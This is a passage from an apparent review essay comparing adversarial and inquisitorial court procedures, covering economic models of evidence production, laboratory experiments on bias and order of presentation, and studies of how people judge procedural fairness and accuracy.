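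Written reasons also have limits. Murray's German-style judges looked for a solid basis for finding the driver negligent because they knew they would have to justify their decision. But they found no good method for putting a figure on the passenger's injury, so they multiplied his medical bills and lost wages by five.

The judge also needs time. In Murray's experiment, the presiding judge spent 5.7 hours on the German version and 4.8 on the American one, a small increase compared with the lawyers' savings. But the state pays for the judge's hours, and if it employs too few judges, the parties will get a hurried inquiry that they can do little to improve with their own money.

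Finally, the judge must form a theory of the case without becoming attached to it. In a German civil case the judge discusses his early impressions with the parties, which gives them a chance to correct him. But lawyers may hesitate to question a witness at length after the judge has finished, because it could imply that the court has not done its job properly. Damaska mentions continental lawyers who consider the examining judge's position "psychologically unbearable" and want something closer to Anglo-American questioning, but would keep the continental commitment to finding the truth. According to Damaska, the main continental approach is to shorten the file the judge reads, so that the judge learns enough to ask useful questions but not enough to decide the case.

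## The view that the better procedure depends on who holds the information

The parties to a dispute usually know more about it than a judge can learn from a file, but a judge has no reason to slant what he learns. Several economists accept both points and have tried to work out when each matters more. Their answers depend mostly on how the evidence is divided between the two sides.

### The best items against the average

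*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats fact-finding as estimating a number from a sample that costs money to collect. In the inquisitorial regime, a neutral official draws the sample and takes the mean. In the adversarial regime, each party submits its most favourable piece of evidence, and the court bases its estimate on the difference between the two. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither regime dominates.

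An example with invented numbers shows why. A court has to decide a driver's share of the blame for hitting a pedestrian, and the true share is 0.5. Each piece of evidence suggests a figure between 0 and 1, with every figure equally likely. The pedestrian's family searches for evidence and presents the item with the highest figure, the driver does the same with the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. A neutral official would find as many items as the two sides combined and average all their figures. The table gives the average squared distance from the truth.

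| Items found by family and driver | Midpoint of the two best items | Mean of all the items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.0099 | 0.0083 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.0041 | 0.0046 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.063 | 0.0083 |

With five items a side, the neutral official does better. The adversarial court overtakes the official at eight a side, and at nine it does slightly better, although it sees only 2 of the 18 items. As each side searches more, its best item gets closer to the edge of the possible range and varies less from case to case, so the midpoint between the two sides' best items quickly becomes more stable.

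This depends on the evidence having firm limits. No item in the example can be more than 0.5 from the truth, so an item at 0.95 proves that the driver's share is at least 0.45. If the evidence follows a bell curve around the truth, with occasional items very far out, each side's strongest items are often flukes. The midpoint's variance is then more than twice the mean's with five items a side, and more than three times with nine. So partisan selection works well when one strong item can rule out the other side's account, as a camera recording might, but badly when the strongest item is likely to come from the least typical witness.

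The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for defenders of advocates. If the family finds nine items and the driver finds one, the court's estimate averages 0.70 instead of 0.50, because the family's best item averages 0.9 and the driver's item averages 0.5. A neutral sample of ten has no such bias. A court that knew how hard each side had searched could correct for the bias by subtracting 0.4 from the family's best item and ignoring the driver's, and would do about as well as the mean of all ten. But courts rarely know how many experts a party consulted before finding the one who testifies.

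One party can often search more thoroughly than the other because it has more money. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial rule always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still think the inquisitorial rule may be better, because the state then controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial rule, individuals' wealth limits that spending, which can lead to large inequalities.

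Equal budgets would not remove every bias. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, consider a court that hears each party's interpretation of the evidence. A lawyer who claims $80,000 in damages instead of $60,000 wins more if the court accepts the claim, but the court is less likely to accept it. When the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation fits the evidence better, its decisions favour the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as the evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart. The table also shows that more evidence on both sides helps the adversarial court.

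### Who knows about the hidden fact

In these models, both sides draw on the same pool of evidence. In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek reported an experiment on a different situation, in which one party knows something that would destroy its own case.

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which two parties had a dispute before a referee. The experimenters decided which party ought to win ("Mr. Right") and which ought to lose ("Mr. Wrong"). In the adversarial version, the parties had complete control over developing and presenting the facts, and the referee was passive until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee both developed the facts and decided the dispute, and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

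Mr. Wrong always held information that discredited him. What the experimenters varied was how much Mr. Right knew about it:

- Under private information, Mr. Right had no idea what Mr. Wrong was hiding.
- Under correlated information, Mr. Right had a clue to its content.

Under private information, the inquisitorial procedure brought out the hidden facts more often and produced more accurate decisions. Under correlated information, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

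Suppose the driver's mechanic had warned him before the crash that his brakes were failing. If the family knows nothing about this, its lawyer has to guess what to ask, and a passive judge won't help. A judge who runs the inquiry can at least ask about the state of the car as a matter of routine. But suppose a neighbour has told the family that the car was at a garage that week. The family's lawyer now has a reason to press the driver about it until he gives a proper answer. A judge in charge of the questioning might not think the garage worth pursuing, and the family can't question the driver themselves. This plausibly explains the results, although the experiment measured only how each procedure performed.

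The letter that Williston kept quiet about was private information, and a judge who demanded the whole correspondence would probably have seen it. American discovery can turn private information into correlated information before trial, because the documents one side hands over give the other side clues. The experiment therefore suggests that partisan questioning will work better with strong discovery, and that a system with neither discovery nor an active judge will leave the most information hidden.

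### When the fact stays hidden

Sometimes neither procedure brings out the decisive fact, and the decision-maker has to rule without it. According to Shin, the adversarial procedure should have an advantage in these cases, because the decision-maker can learn from the silence of the better-informed party. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, tested this with a subset of the data from the 2000 experiment and found instead that the inquisitorial decision-makers were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

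The abstract of an earlier working paper by Block and Parker (2000) indicates why. The decision-makers did not reason as Shin had assumed, and those in the adversarial procedure had a stronger tendency to divide the stake equally. Dewatripont and Tirole had similarly predicted moderate outcomes from advocates and extreme ones from a single investigator, but in their theory outcomes are moderate because two advocates find evidence that cancels out. In these experimental cases the decisive evidence never appeared, so the decision-makers may have split the money because they did not know who was right.

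Splitting the money is reasonable when the arbitrator really doesn't know who is at fault, but it leads to large errors when the parties' silence is informative. In the earlier example with the driver's camera, both parties were silent in 40 cases, and the driver was at fault in 35 of them. Suppose each dispute is worth $100. An arbitrator who always awards the family the full amount is wrong by $100 in 5 cases, or by $12.50 on average. One who always splits the money is wrong by $50 every time. The result is a serious problem for Shin's argument, at least for untrained decision-makers. Professional judges see many similar cases, so they might be better at noticing what evidence a party should have been able to produce.

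### The cost of exaggerating

In the models discussed so far, the parties hide evidence but do not distort it. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2011) let them exaggerate at a cost. Both parties know the true damages, but the judge knows only the average for such cases. The inquisitorial judge in this model decides whether to hear neither party, one or both. He does not investigate, because in civil cases the parties present most of the evidence even under inquisitorial procedure.

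They begin with parties who can only tell the truth or stay silent. Suppose the average award is $50,000 and testifying costs $5,000. Under adversarial procedure, the family testifies only if its true loss is at least $55,000, and the driver only if it is $45,000 or less. Otherwise both stay silent and the judge awards $50,000. They never both testify, because a second truthful statement would add expense without changing the award.

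Suppose losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. In 100 cases under the adversarial procedure, the parties spend $400,000 on testimony. They stay silent in about 20 of those cases, and the judge is then wrong by about $2,500 on average. An inquisitorial judge who always hears one party makes no errors, but the testimony costs $500,000. One who never hears anyone costs the parties nothing but is wrong by about $16,000 on average. So the inquisitorial procedure is better if accuracy matters very little or a great deal, and the adversarial procedure is better in between, because the parties testify only when enough money is at stake.

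The parties can then inflate their claims, and bigger distortions cost more, for instance because experts charge more for them. In an earlier version of the paper, Emons and Fluet (2009) work out how much a party will exaggerate. A party whose testimony is barely worth giving tells the truth. The further the true amount is from the average, the more the party exaggerates, up to the point where adding another dollar to the claim costs a dollar to support. The judge knows this, subtracts the right amount and reaches the correct figure. The party still has to pay for the exaggeration, because a judge who expects inflated claims would undervalue an honest one.

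Hearing both sides can reduce this waste. If the judge averages two slanted claims, each extra dollar of exaggeration moves the award by fifty cents, so each party exaggerates half as much. If the cost of distortion rises with its square, the two together spend half as much on it as a single party would. Emons and Fluet conclude that an inquisitorial judge who insists on hearing both sides does better when distortion is expensive and appearing to testify is cheap, however much accuracy matters.

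The model is a useful correction to the idea that every exaggeration causes an error, but its judge is unrealistically good at discounting exaggeration. Frank's coached witness sounds certain, and a judge who doesn't know how much she was coached can't adjust for it.

### Spending, settlement and care

Adversarial procedure also affects what people do before they reach a court. Guerra and colleagues modelled this as a three-stage game and had people play it for money in a laboratory. A potential defendant first decides whether to take care, which costs something but makes an accident less likely. If there is an accident, the two sides can settle. If they don't, they go to court, where each chooses how much to spend. The higher spender wins, except that the party in the right gets a head start. A larger head start represents a more inquisitorial system, in which the judge's own findings count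 for more.

Suppose the dispute is worth $100 and compare head starts of $20 and $60. In the model's equilibrium:

| | Head start of $20 | Head start of $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending by both sides in court | $80 | $40 |
| Chance that the party in the right wins | 52% | 68% |
| Range of settlements both sides would accept | $80 wide | $40 wide |
| What a careful defendant saves in court compared with a careless one | $20 | $60 |

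When the trial is cheaper and more predictable, the parties gain less by avoiding it, so they should settle less often. Potential defendants should also take more care, because a court is more likely to recognise that they did.

The experimental results mostly supported this view. Under the more inquisitorial rules, participants spent less on litigation and settled fewer cases, and careful defendants won more often. Potential defendants also took more care, but this difference was not always statistically significant.

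These findings are better evidence about the cost of litigation than about the accuracy of verdicts. The experimenters gave the head start to the party in the right, so they assumed that the judge's inquiry favors the correct side and could not test whether it does. Guerra and colleagues remark that scholars have not seriously questioned the supposed superior expertise of continental judges. If judges sometimes gave the head start to the wrong party, cheaper litigation could come with more wrong verdicts.

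The result on settlement also makes real courts harder to compare. If more disputes settle under adversarial procedure, the cases that go to trial will be a different mix, and perhaps a harder one, so a higher error rate in those trials would not prove that the procedure was worse.

### Testing what a party has left out

Adversarial procedure uses cross-examination to deal with a party who tells only part of the truth. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering the truth, while Frankel thought it could make an honest witness look like a liar. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents a model in which both can be right.

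The parties in the model search for evidence, which they can withhold but can't fake. Sometimes only one piece of evidence exists, and sometimes there is a second that settles the matter. When a party submits only the first piece, the court doesn't know whether the party is hiding the second. Cross-examination tests this imperfectly, and the opposing lawyer chooses questions to make the witness fail.

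Suppose 100 families each produce a witness who blames the driver. Eighty of the families have told the court everything and are right, while the other 20 are hiding a recording that shows the driver was careful. Without cross-examination, the court believes all 100 families and is wrong 20 times.

Now the driver's lawyer may cross-examine. He would like every family to fail, but if most of those who failed were honest, the court would no longer rule against a family for failing. The best he can do is a test that equal numbers of honest and dishonest families fail, say 15 of each. The court finds for the driver in those 30 cases. It is wrong about the 15 honest families and about the 5 dishonest ones who passed, so it still makes 20 errors, but 15 of them now harm families instead of the driver.

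The number of errors then rises, because the parties search less. A family that finds a good witness now wins in only 70 cases instead of 100, so it has less reason to look for one. The driver also has less reason to look for evidence, since he can attack the family's witness instead.

Fluet and Lanzi find that the remedy is redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions. In the example, suppose this repairs the damage for 12 of the 15 honest families and 5 of the 15 dishonest ones. The court is then wrong about 3 honest families and 10 dishonest ones, or 13 cases instead of 20. Parties still have less reason to search for evidence than they would without cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on whether the gain in information outweighs the loss of evidence.

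Fluet and Lanzi say that the court, rather than a partisan, can ask the questions that repair the damage. The little-used German rule on cross-examination already provides for this. They also mention a proposal for American college hearings on sexual assault, under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones.

The court in this model knows how often honest witnesses fail under cross-examination and gives failure the correct weight. Jurors who think honest witnesses never fail would make more mistakes than the model predicts. If jurors ignore a failure that should matter, cross-examination is less useful to both sides. Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence on how cross-examination works, so their result is a reason to pair it with further questioning, but it doesn't estimate how much cross-examination helps.

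### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Guerra and colleagues could name only four earlier experiments that compared the two procedures. One of them, Block and Parker's, reused data from another, so the two findings about hidden facts come from the same participants and neither independently confirms the other.

Participants in such experiments are usually students, and the tasks leave out most of the work of lawyers and judges. The experimenters hand Mr. Wrong the damaging fact, so nobody has to find the mechanic, persuade him to talk or check whether he is lying. That one fact also decides the case, whereas in a real trial the brakes might be one of a dozen disputed points, and their condition might not settle who was at fault. A trained cross-examiner would probably get more out of a clue than a student can, and a career judge with a file would probably ask better questions than a student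 referee. These experiments can't show which procedure would gain more from experienced professionals.

For these reasons, the size of the effects in the laboratory is a poor guide to courts. The reversal itself is more credible, because the experiment changed only whether Mr. Right had a clue. It is good evidence against the claim that one procedure is always better at bringing out hidden facts.

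It is less clear how a legal system could use this finding. A court would need to know at the start whether only one side holds the decisive fact, and a party with something to hide won't say so. Parker, one of the experimenters, has proposed leaving the choice to the parties. In *Comparative Civil Procedure and Transnational "Harmonization"* (2009), he opposes plans for a uniform procedure in international commercial disputes. He argues that different disputes need different procedures, and that businesses can choose the rules in their contracts because they bear the consequences. This suits two companies that negotiate before they know which of them will have something to hide. It doesn't help with a road death, because the driver and the pedestrian had no chance to agree on a procedure beforehand.

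## Whether hearing two advocates offsets a bias the judge already holds

In most of the experiments and models described so far, the decision-maker had no prior opinion about the dispute. Fuller's argument for advocates concerned judges who already have an opinion or form one too early. The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind tested his argument in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). For them, as for Fuller, bias meant judging too quickly by what is familiar.

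### Fifty facts about a tavern brawl

College students played the judges and had to decide whether a man who used force against his assailant in a tavern brawl had stayed within the limits of self-defence. According to Damaska, the researchers told them that the man acted unlawfully if he used more force than he thought necessary or more than a reasonable person would have thought necessary. The researchers wrote fifty short statements of fact, scaled so that 25 suggested the force was justified and 25 suggested it was not.

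Diamond and Zeisel's (1977) review of *Procedural Justice*, the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments, explains how the researchers created the bias. The researchers read half of the students a series of other cases, in most of which the same kind of action turned out to be unlawful. The other half began without the expectation that the action would be unlawful.

All the students then heard the same fifty facts. In the adversarial version, two presenters sat at separate tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each announced the 25 facts that helped their side. In the inquisitorial version, one presenter announced all fifty, also in two blocks, one incriminating and one exonerating. The researchers also varied which block came first. In both versions the student judges only listened.

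Students who had been led to expect that the force was unlawful convicted more often, and the expectation swayed them significantly more when one person presented the facts than when two did. Among students without that expectation, the number of presenters made no significant difference. The side the students heard last also had more influence on them.

The judges also gave their opinions partway through. Opinions differed most between the two versions at this point, among biased judges who had so far heard only the incriminating block. Their expectation influenced them less if they had heard the block from a prosecutor than if they had heard it from the lone presenter.

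Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges expect advocates to slant things, and so discount what they say, but are less critical of a lone presenter, who seems balanced. This can't fully explain the result, because a judge who gives less weight to both advocates has less evidence to set against his first opinion and should rely on that opinion more. To weaken the bias, the discount has to fall mainly on the incriminating facts. The interim opinions suggest how this might happen. Someone who hears 25 damaging facts from a prosecutor knows that the defence has yet to speak, but someone who hears them from an apparently neutral person may take them for the whole story. If so, a neutral presenter might do nearly as well by mixing the two kinds of fact, or by warning the judges at the start that half of the facts would help the defendant, but the researchers tried neither approach.

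### Who speaks last

The advantage of speaking last is also a bias, but it arises during the hearing rather than from the judge's prior beliefs. Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that Thibaut and Walker distinguished external from internal bias and claimed that adversarial procedure was better at combating both.

Lawyers had long worried more about the side that speaks first. Lawson's *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (1968) reviewed experiments on persuasion and found that the first of two equally strong messages usually had more effect, though only under certain conditions. Teachers of trial advocacy have a reason to expect the same in court. According to Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), a listener who adopts the story in the opening statement will accept later facts that fit it and play down or explain away those that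 don't.

In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli varied which side went first, and whether each side built up from its weakest points to its strongest or began with its strongest. Two actors argued the sides aloud, according to Crimiscope, a University of Lausanne bulletin. The side that went last had a significant advantage in three of the four combinations.

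In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982) objected that experiments like this didn't follow the course of a real trial. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, changed the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found that early evidence counted for more. Other studies also conflict. An experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) suggests one possible reason. Participants who estimated the probability of guilt after every new piece of evidence always gave more weight to the evidence that came last. Those who gave a single estimate at the end gave it more weight only if they had also received background information. Participants in the 1972 experiment gave opinions partway through, which may have strengthened the effect being measured.

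*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reviews these studies and reports two larger experiments, with 221 and 332 participants. Participants read about a company that accused an employee of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and a confident eyewitness placed him at the scene, but someone else had seen him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in that time. Some participants read the incriminating facts first, some read the exonerating facts first, and a third group read the two kinds in roughly alternating order. In both experiments, the evidence that came last counted for more.

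They also asked some participants, halfway through, which verdict they were leaning towards. Stating a leaning made no difference to the order effect, though it should have made people cling to their view if Fuller was right that an early theory soon becomes a conclusion. This is some evidence against Fuller's psychological claim, but the participants knew that their leaning did not bind them, and they had spent only a few minutes on the case. A judge who has studied a file for weeks and planned the hearing around a theory has put far more work into it.

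Unlike the tavern brawl, the theft case had something close to a right answer. In the version Engel and colleagues used, the evidence, combined mathematically, made the employee's guilt more than 99.9 per cent probable. So if hearing the exonerating facts last led some participants to acquit him, those acquittals were probably mistakes. Engel and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving the defendant the last word, as German law does, because they want to prevent false convictions. In American federal trials, by contrast, the prosecution closes first, the defence replies, and the prosecution then rebuts.

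Going last may be an advantage even if everyone's memory and attention are reliable. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2022), in *The order of presentation in trials*, analyse a contest in which both sides can call the same witnesses and the witnesses can't lie. They show that a litigant may prefer to go second but never prefers to go first. Presumably this is because the second litigant can choose witnesses in light of what the court has already heard.

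An adversarial trial is exposed to these effects because it divides the evidence into two cases and has to put one of them last. Spottswood, writing in the *Tennessee Law Review*, proposes keeping both advocates but removing their opening statements and their control over the order of proof. Instead, a neutral person, who could be the presiding judge in a jury trial, would open with a statement of the dispute and decide the order of the witnesses, unless the parties agree on something else. Spottswood suggests trying this first in a random selection of jurisdictions, which would give much better evidence than another mock trial.

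### When the expectation is right

In the 1972 experiment, judges given the same facts and the same expectation reached different verdicts depending on who presented the facts. An ideal reasoner would have reached the same verdict either way, so the presentation clearly affected how far the judges followed their expectation. It is much harder to say which group did better.

Damaska objects that nobody had decided whether the man in the tavern acted lawfully, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right. Thibaut, Walker and Lind relied on the common belief that a judge who expects guilt will make more mistakes, but they gave the case no correct verdict to check this against.

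Balanced evidence makes the problem of a judge's existing bias worse. When 25 facts point one way and 25 equally strong facts point the other, they cancel out, and the judge is left with whatever he believed at the start. That belief came from similar cases, which are often a sensible basis for judgment.

Suppose that 100 judges each hear one such evenly balanced case, after learning that this kind of force is usually unlawful. They could all follow the expectation and convict, or they could put it aside and in effect toss a coin. With invented numbers, the errors would be as follows:

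| Cases in which the force really was unlawful | Errors if the judges follow the expectation | Average errors if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 of 100 | 70 | 50 |

A procedure that helps judges resist an expectation makes them less accurate if the expectation is sound and more accurate if it is badly wrong. The students could not tell which it was, because the researchers had chosen the cases. Both kinds of expectation occur in real courts. A judge who has seen hundreds of bar fights may have a fair idea of how they usually go, while a juror may have picked up a prejudice from the news. Damaska quotes Jeremy Bentham, who thought that judges grow so used to seeing criminals that they are generally prejudiced against the accused. But if most of the people a court tries are guilty, this prejudice will also produce many correct guesses.

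There is still a good legal reason to resist an expectation of guilt. A criminal court has to presume innocence, and a 70 per cent chance of guilt falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the court should acquit in all 100 balanced cases, including the 70 in which the defendant is guilty. Resisting the expectation reduces false convictions, even where it adds to the total number of errors. Damaska also suspects that if the students had received the instruction on reasonable doubt, the difference between one presenter and two might have disappeared even among the biased students.

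A slight expectation also has an unusually large effect when the evidence is perfectly balanced. Damaska compares the student judges to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and needs some impulse to move at all. If the evidence had been 40 facts to 10, the same expectation would probably have changed far fewer verdicts. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to very close cases but a poor one to the average trial. This limitation matters less than it might seem, since the choice of procedure probably matters most in close cases.

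### A presenter is not an investigating judge

Damaska also objects to what the students were judging. The presenters told them fifty things, which they apparently had to accept as true before deciding what followed in law. They heard no witnesses and didn't decide whom to believe. He thinks this resembles closing speeches much more than the taking of evidence. Inquisitorial trials already end with two opposing speeches, so even conclusive proof that two speakers are better than one at this stage would not favour either system.

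The inquisitorial version also lacked the main feature of that procedure, a judge who questions the witnesses himself. Thibaut, Walker and Lind recognised this, but considered their simulation a considerable movement toward the pure models. Damaska restates their result more narrowly, as showing that in close cases, hearing two people sum up established facts protects better against an expectation of guilt than hearing one.

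It isn't obvious which way the missing features would have changed the result, and an experiment with a silent audience can't measure their effects. A judge who can ask questions might resolve his doubts about the defendant, but one who expects guilt might ask only questions that confirm it. An investigating judge's expectation usually comes from the case file, so it may be more accurate than one based on other people's cases, but also harder to change.

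Diamond and Zeisel were more generous, calling the bias experiment one of the best in the book and praising Thibaut and Walker's ingenious manipulations and careful controls. But they thought the book as a whole compared versions of the two systems that differed more than the real ones do. Lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic suggest most of the evidence and argue against each other, and a strong American judge sometimes steps into the questioning. They therefore called some of the book's inquisitorial procedures "only parodies of the real world", such as one in which a judge learns everything by questioning the parties and stops when he has heard enough. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the laboratory procedure doesn't accurately represent the real one. Diamond and Zeisel added that the best arrangement might lie between the two extremes, in a range the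 experiments had not tested.

They also doubted that college students could stand in for the public. Thibaut and Walker's team repeated their experiments in France, Germany and England, which is a useful check on whether a result holds only for Americans. But the participants were still students who heard the same fifty facts and had no witnesses to question.

The argument over such experiments started with *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973), a critique in the *University of Colorado Law Review*. Thibaut, Walker and Lind answered it the same year in *In Response to Professor Brett*. The argument continued in 1979, when Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson published a critique of Thibaut and Walker in *Law and Human Behavior*. The same volume carried an article by Lind and Walker on using the laboratory to test and develop theories about law, including when research needs to reproduce reality.

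*Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) had already set out the core of the team's defence. A survey measuring how common an opinion is needs a random sample of the population, but a laboratory study testing a theory about how one factor affects another doesn't depend on random sampling in the same way.

Anderson and Hayden renewed their criticism in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* (1981), this time of a plea-bargaining simulation. They argued that research cannot support meaningful policy conclusions unless it resembles the real setting structurally, sociologically and conceptually. The reply, *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions* (1981), argued that they had misunderstood Lind and Walker's position and the nature of theory, and had drawn unnecessary distinctions between kinds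 of resemblance.

Lind and Walker's side has the stronger argument if the claim is only psychological. Fuller said that hearing a case from two partisans helps a person hold off a familiar conclusion, and a laboratory experiment can test that with just a person, a familiar conclusion and two partisans. But Thibaut and Walker also recommended adversarial hearings for disputes over disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions, and criticised rules that gave judges more control over the parties. To support those positions, an experiment has to compare adversarial hearings with something like what an agency or a judge would really do, and here the critics were right. Their objections apply less strongly to the team's other well-known experiment, in which students playing lawyers paid for facts, because it let the students decide what to look for.

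### Preferring a procedure and trusting its verdicts

Thibaut and Walker also studied which procedure people like. Their results on accuracy and satisfaction are easy to confuse because both came from the same laboratory and both favored adversarial procedure.

Diamond and Zeisel report an experiment in which students from the United States, England, France and Germany could choose between an adversarial hearing and three alternatives that gave the court more control. All four groups preferred the adversarial hearing, which Diamond and Zeisel found impressive because the French and German students had grown up under other systems. In a similar study, *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, Lind, Erickson and colleagues (1978) asked 178 university students in the same four countries to imagine themselves as plaintiff or defendant and rate four procedures. The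 students generally preferred those that the disputants controlled. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) later described the national differences across this line of research as minor.

But the countries were all Western. *Procedural Justice and Culture* points out that Western cultures value autonomy and competition, which might explain why people there like to run their own cases.

LaTour and colleagues went into more detail with 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg. The dispute was an assault case in which ten statements favoured the plaintiff and four favoured the defendant, and the winner was to receive five dollars or the equivalent in marks. The students considered twelve procedures, from bargaining without a third party to a judge with complete control. Some compared the procedures with one another, while others rated them on fifteen qualities. Americans and Germans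 saw them in much the same way. One of the three resulting scales closely tracked each side's chance to present evidence and the likelihood of a decision close to the truth. The adversarial procedure came highest on that scale, and an active judge working with a single court investigator came near the bottom.

These students apparently believed that adversarial hearings were more accurate, but their belief doesn't make it so. An earlier experiment by the same team, which LaTour and colleagues summarise, suggests another reason to prefer them. All the participants liked the adversarial procedure best, but those with the evidence against them liked it more, and inquisitorial procedures less, than those with the evidence on their side. People who didn't yet know which position they would be in preferred procedures that they thought helped the disadvantaged party, as long as both sides had a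 hearing. Someone who might end up with the weaker evidence may reasonably want that protection. But in a dispute over facts, the side with the weaker evidence is usually wrong, so a procedure that helps it will not necessarily be more accurate.

LaTour's *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction* (1978) shows even more clearly that a procedure can satisfy people without being accurate. He put on trial 99 male students who believed they were innocent. The procedures began with a single investigator and added, one at a time, a second attorney, an attorney on the defendant's own side, and a free choice of attorney. Defendants became significantly more satisfied with the procedure only when all three features were present. The same three features made them more satisfied with a guilty verdict. A person who believes he is innocent and loses will therefore accept the result more readily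 if he chose his own lawyer. That may be good for public order, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Among another 124 students who watched, only having two attorneys instead of one raised satisfaction.

The preference is less universal when people read about courts as they really work. Anderson and Otto (2003), in *Perceptions of fairness in the justice system*, complain that most participants in earlier studies were Americans who read descriptions of each system in its pure form. They gave Dutch and American participants short, realistic descriptions, and each group clearly preferred its own country's system. Participants still rated the adversarial system as more likely to bring out all the evidence and to give both victim and defendant a say. People seem to be able to recognize these advantages in a procedure and still prefer the one they know.

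By 1978, Thibaut and Walker themselves no longer defended adversarial procedure mainly on grounds of accuracy. In *A Theory of Procedure*, they divided disputes into two kinds, as Sevier (2020) explains in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*. They argued that an official should control the evidence and settle the dispute when it is about what is true, such as a scientific question, but that the parties should control the evidence when the dispute is about how to divide something fairly between people with opposed interests. They put all legal cases in the second kind. That is hard to accept in the case of the driver accused of running a red light, because the court first has to find out what colour the light was.

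*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) reports two studies of how the public sees the two procedures. In the first, participants thought that the adversarial system produced more justice than truth, and the inquisitorial system more truth than justice. They also thought that the inquisitorial system produced more truth than the adversarial one, but less justice. These results held for both civil and criminal disputes, and they conflict with what the students in Chapel Hill and Hamburg believed about truth. In the second study, litigants' opinions of the truth and justice that an adversarial system provides depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their opinions of the inquisitorial system did not.

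Neither set of opinions can settle which procedure is more accurate, because almost nobody can check a court's findings. But they do matter to whether people accept a court's decisions. In Sevier's three later experiments, participants were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the dispute, for instance when an inquisitorial court decided a case that turned on facts. The participants did not share Thibaut and Walker's view that every legal case is about fairness. They thought that a murder case where the killer's identity is in doubt has much more to do with truth than with justice, and they made a similar distinction within a single trial between deciding liability and deciding punishment.

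## How many facts advocates uncover, and how far they distort them

The student judges in the 1972 tavern experiment heard fifty facts that the researchers had chosen. In a real case, someone has to find the facts and decide which of them the court will hear. A year later, the same team, Lind and colleagues, studied whether attorneys who are trying to win discover more facts than attorneys who are trying to help the court, and how much of what they find they pass on.

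### Buying facts

They had 104 first-year law students play attorneys in a very similar case. Two old friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily and met in a tavern to talk about it. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed him in the stomach with a piece of glass. As before, the only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

Each student had five chances to buy any number of facts about the case. The facts cost points, which the students believed would affect their pay. Each fact cost more than the one before, much as a real lawyer can easily talk to nearby witnesses but has to work to find distant ones.

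Half of the students were client-centred attorneys, who had to advance one party's interests and expected to earn more if that party won. The other half were court-centred. Their instructions were to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also told each student which kind of attorney was on the other side. Finally, they controlled what the students discovered, so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts favoured the student's side. (Court-centred attorneys had no side, so for them the researchers counted the facts against a client-centred opponent or, if there was none, picked a party arbitrarily.)

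The table gives the average number of facts each attorney bought.

| Facts favouring the attorney's side | Court-centred attorney, court-centred opponent | Court-centred attorney, client-centred opponent | Client-centred attorney, court-centred opponent | Client-centred attorney, client-centred opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
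| 75% | 23.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

When only a quarter of the facts were favourable, the client-centred attorneys bought significantly more facts than the court-centred ones. At 50 and 75 per cent there was no significant difference. Lind and colleagues therefore concluded that partisans investigate more thoroughly only when the early evidence is plainly against them. They suggest that a court-centred attorney stops when he is confident about what happened, while a client-centred attorney stops when he has enough to win. With favourable or balanced facts, both stop at about the same time, but with unfavourable facts the client-centred attorney has to keep investigating.

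The court-centred students bought around twenty facts each. This is more than one would expect from Dewatripont and Tirole's model, since they had no stake in the decision and paid for every fact. They may have just wanted to do the exercise properly.

In the bottom row, the client-centred attorneys bought about five fewer facts than the court-centred ones, a gap nearly as large as the one in the top row but in the opposite direction. Each average comes from only eight to ten students, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that partisans with strong cases search as hard as neutral attorneys do, and they may well search less.

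### What the judge would have heard

The students then chose which facts to send to the judge, and Lind and colleagues measured how slanted each selection was. An attorney who sent the same mix of helpful and unhelpful facts he had found scored 0, and one who found 5 helpful facts in 20 and sent only those 5 would have scored 1. Client-centred attorneys averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, and court-centred attorneys between 0.01 and 0.15.

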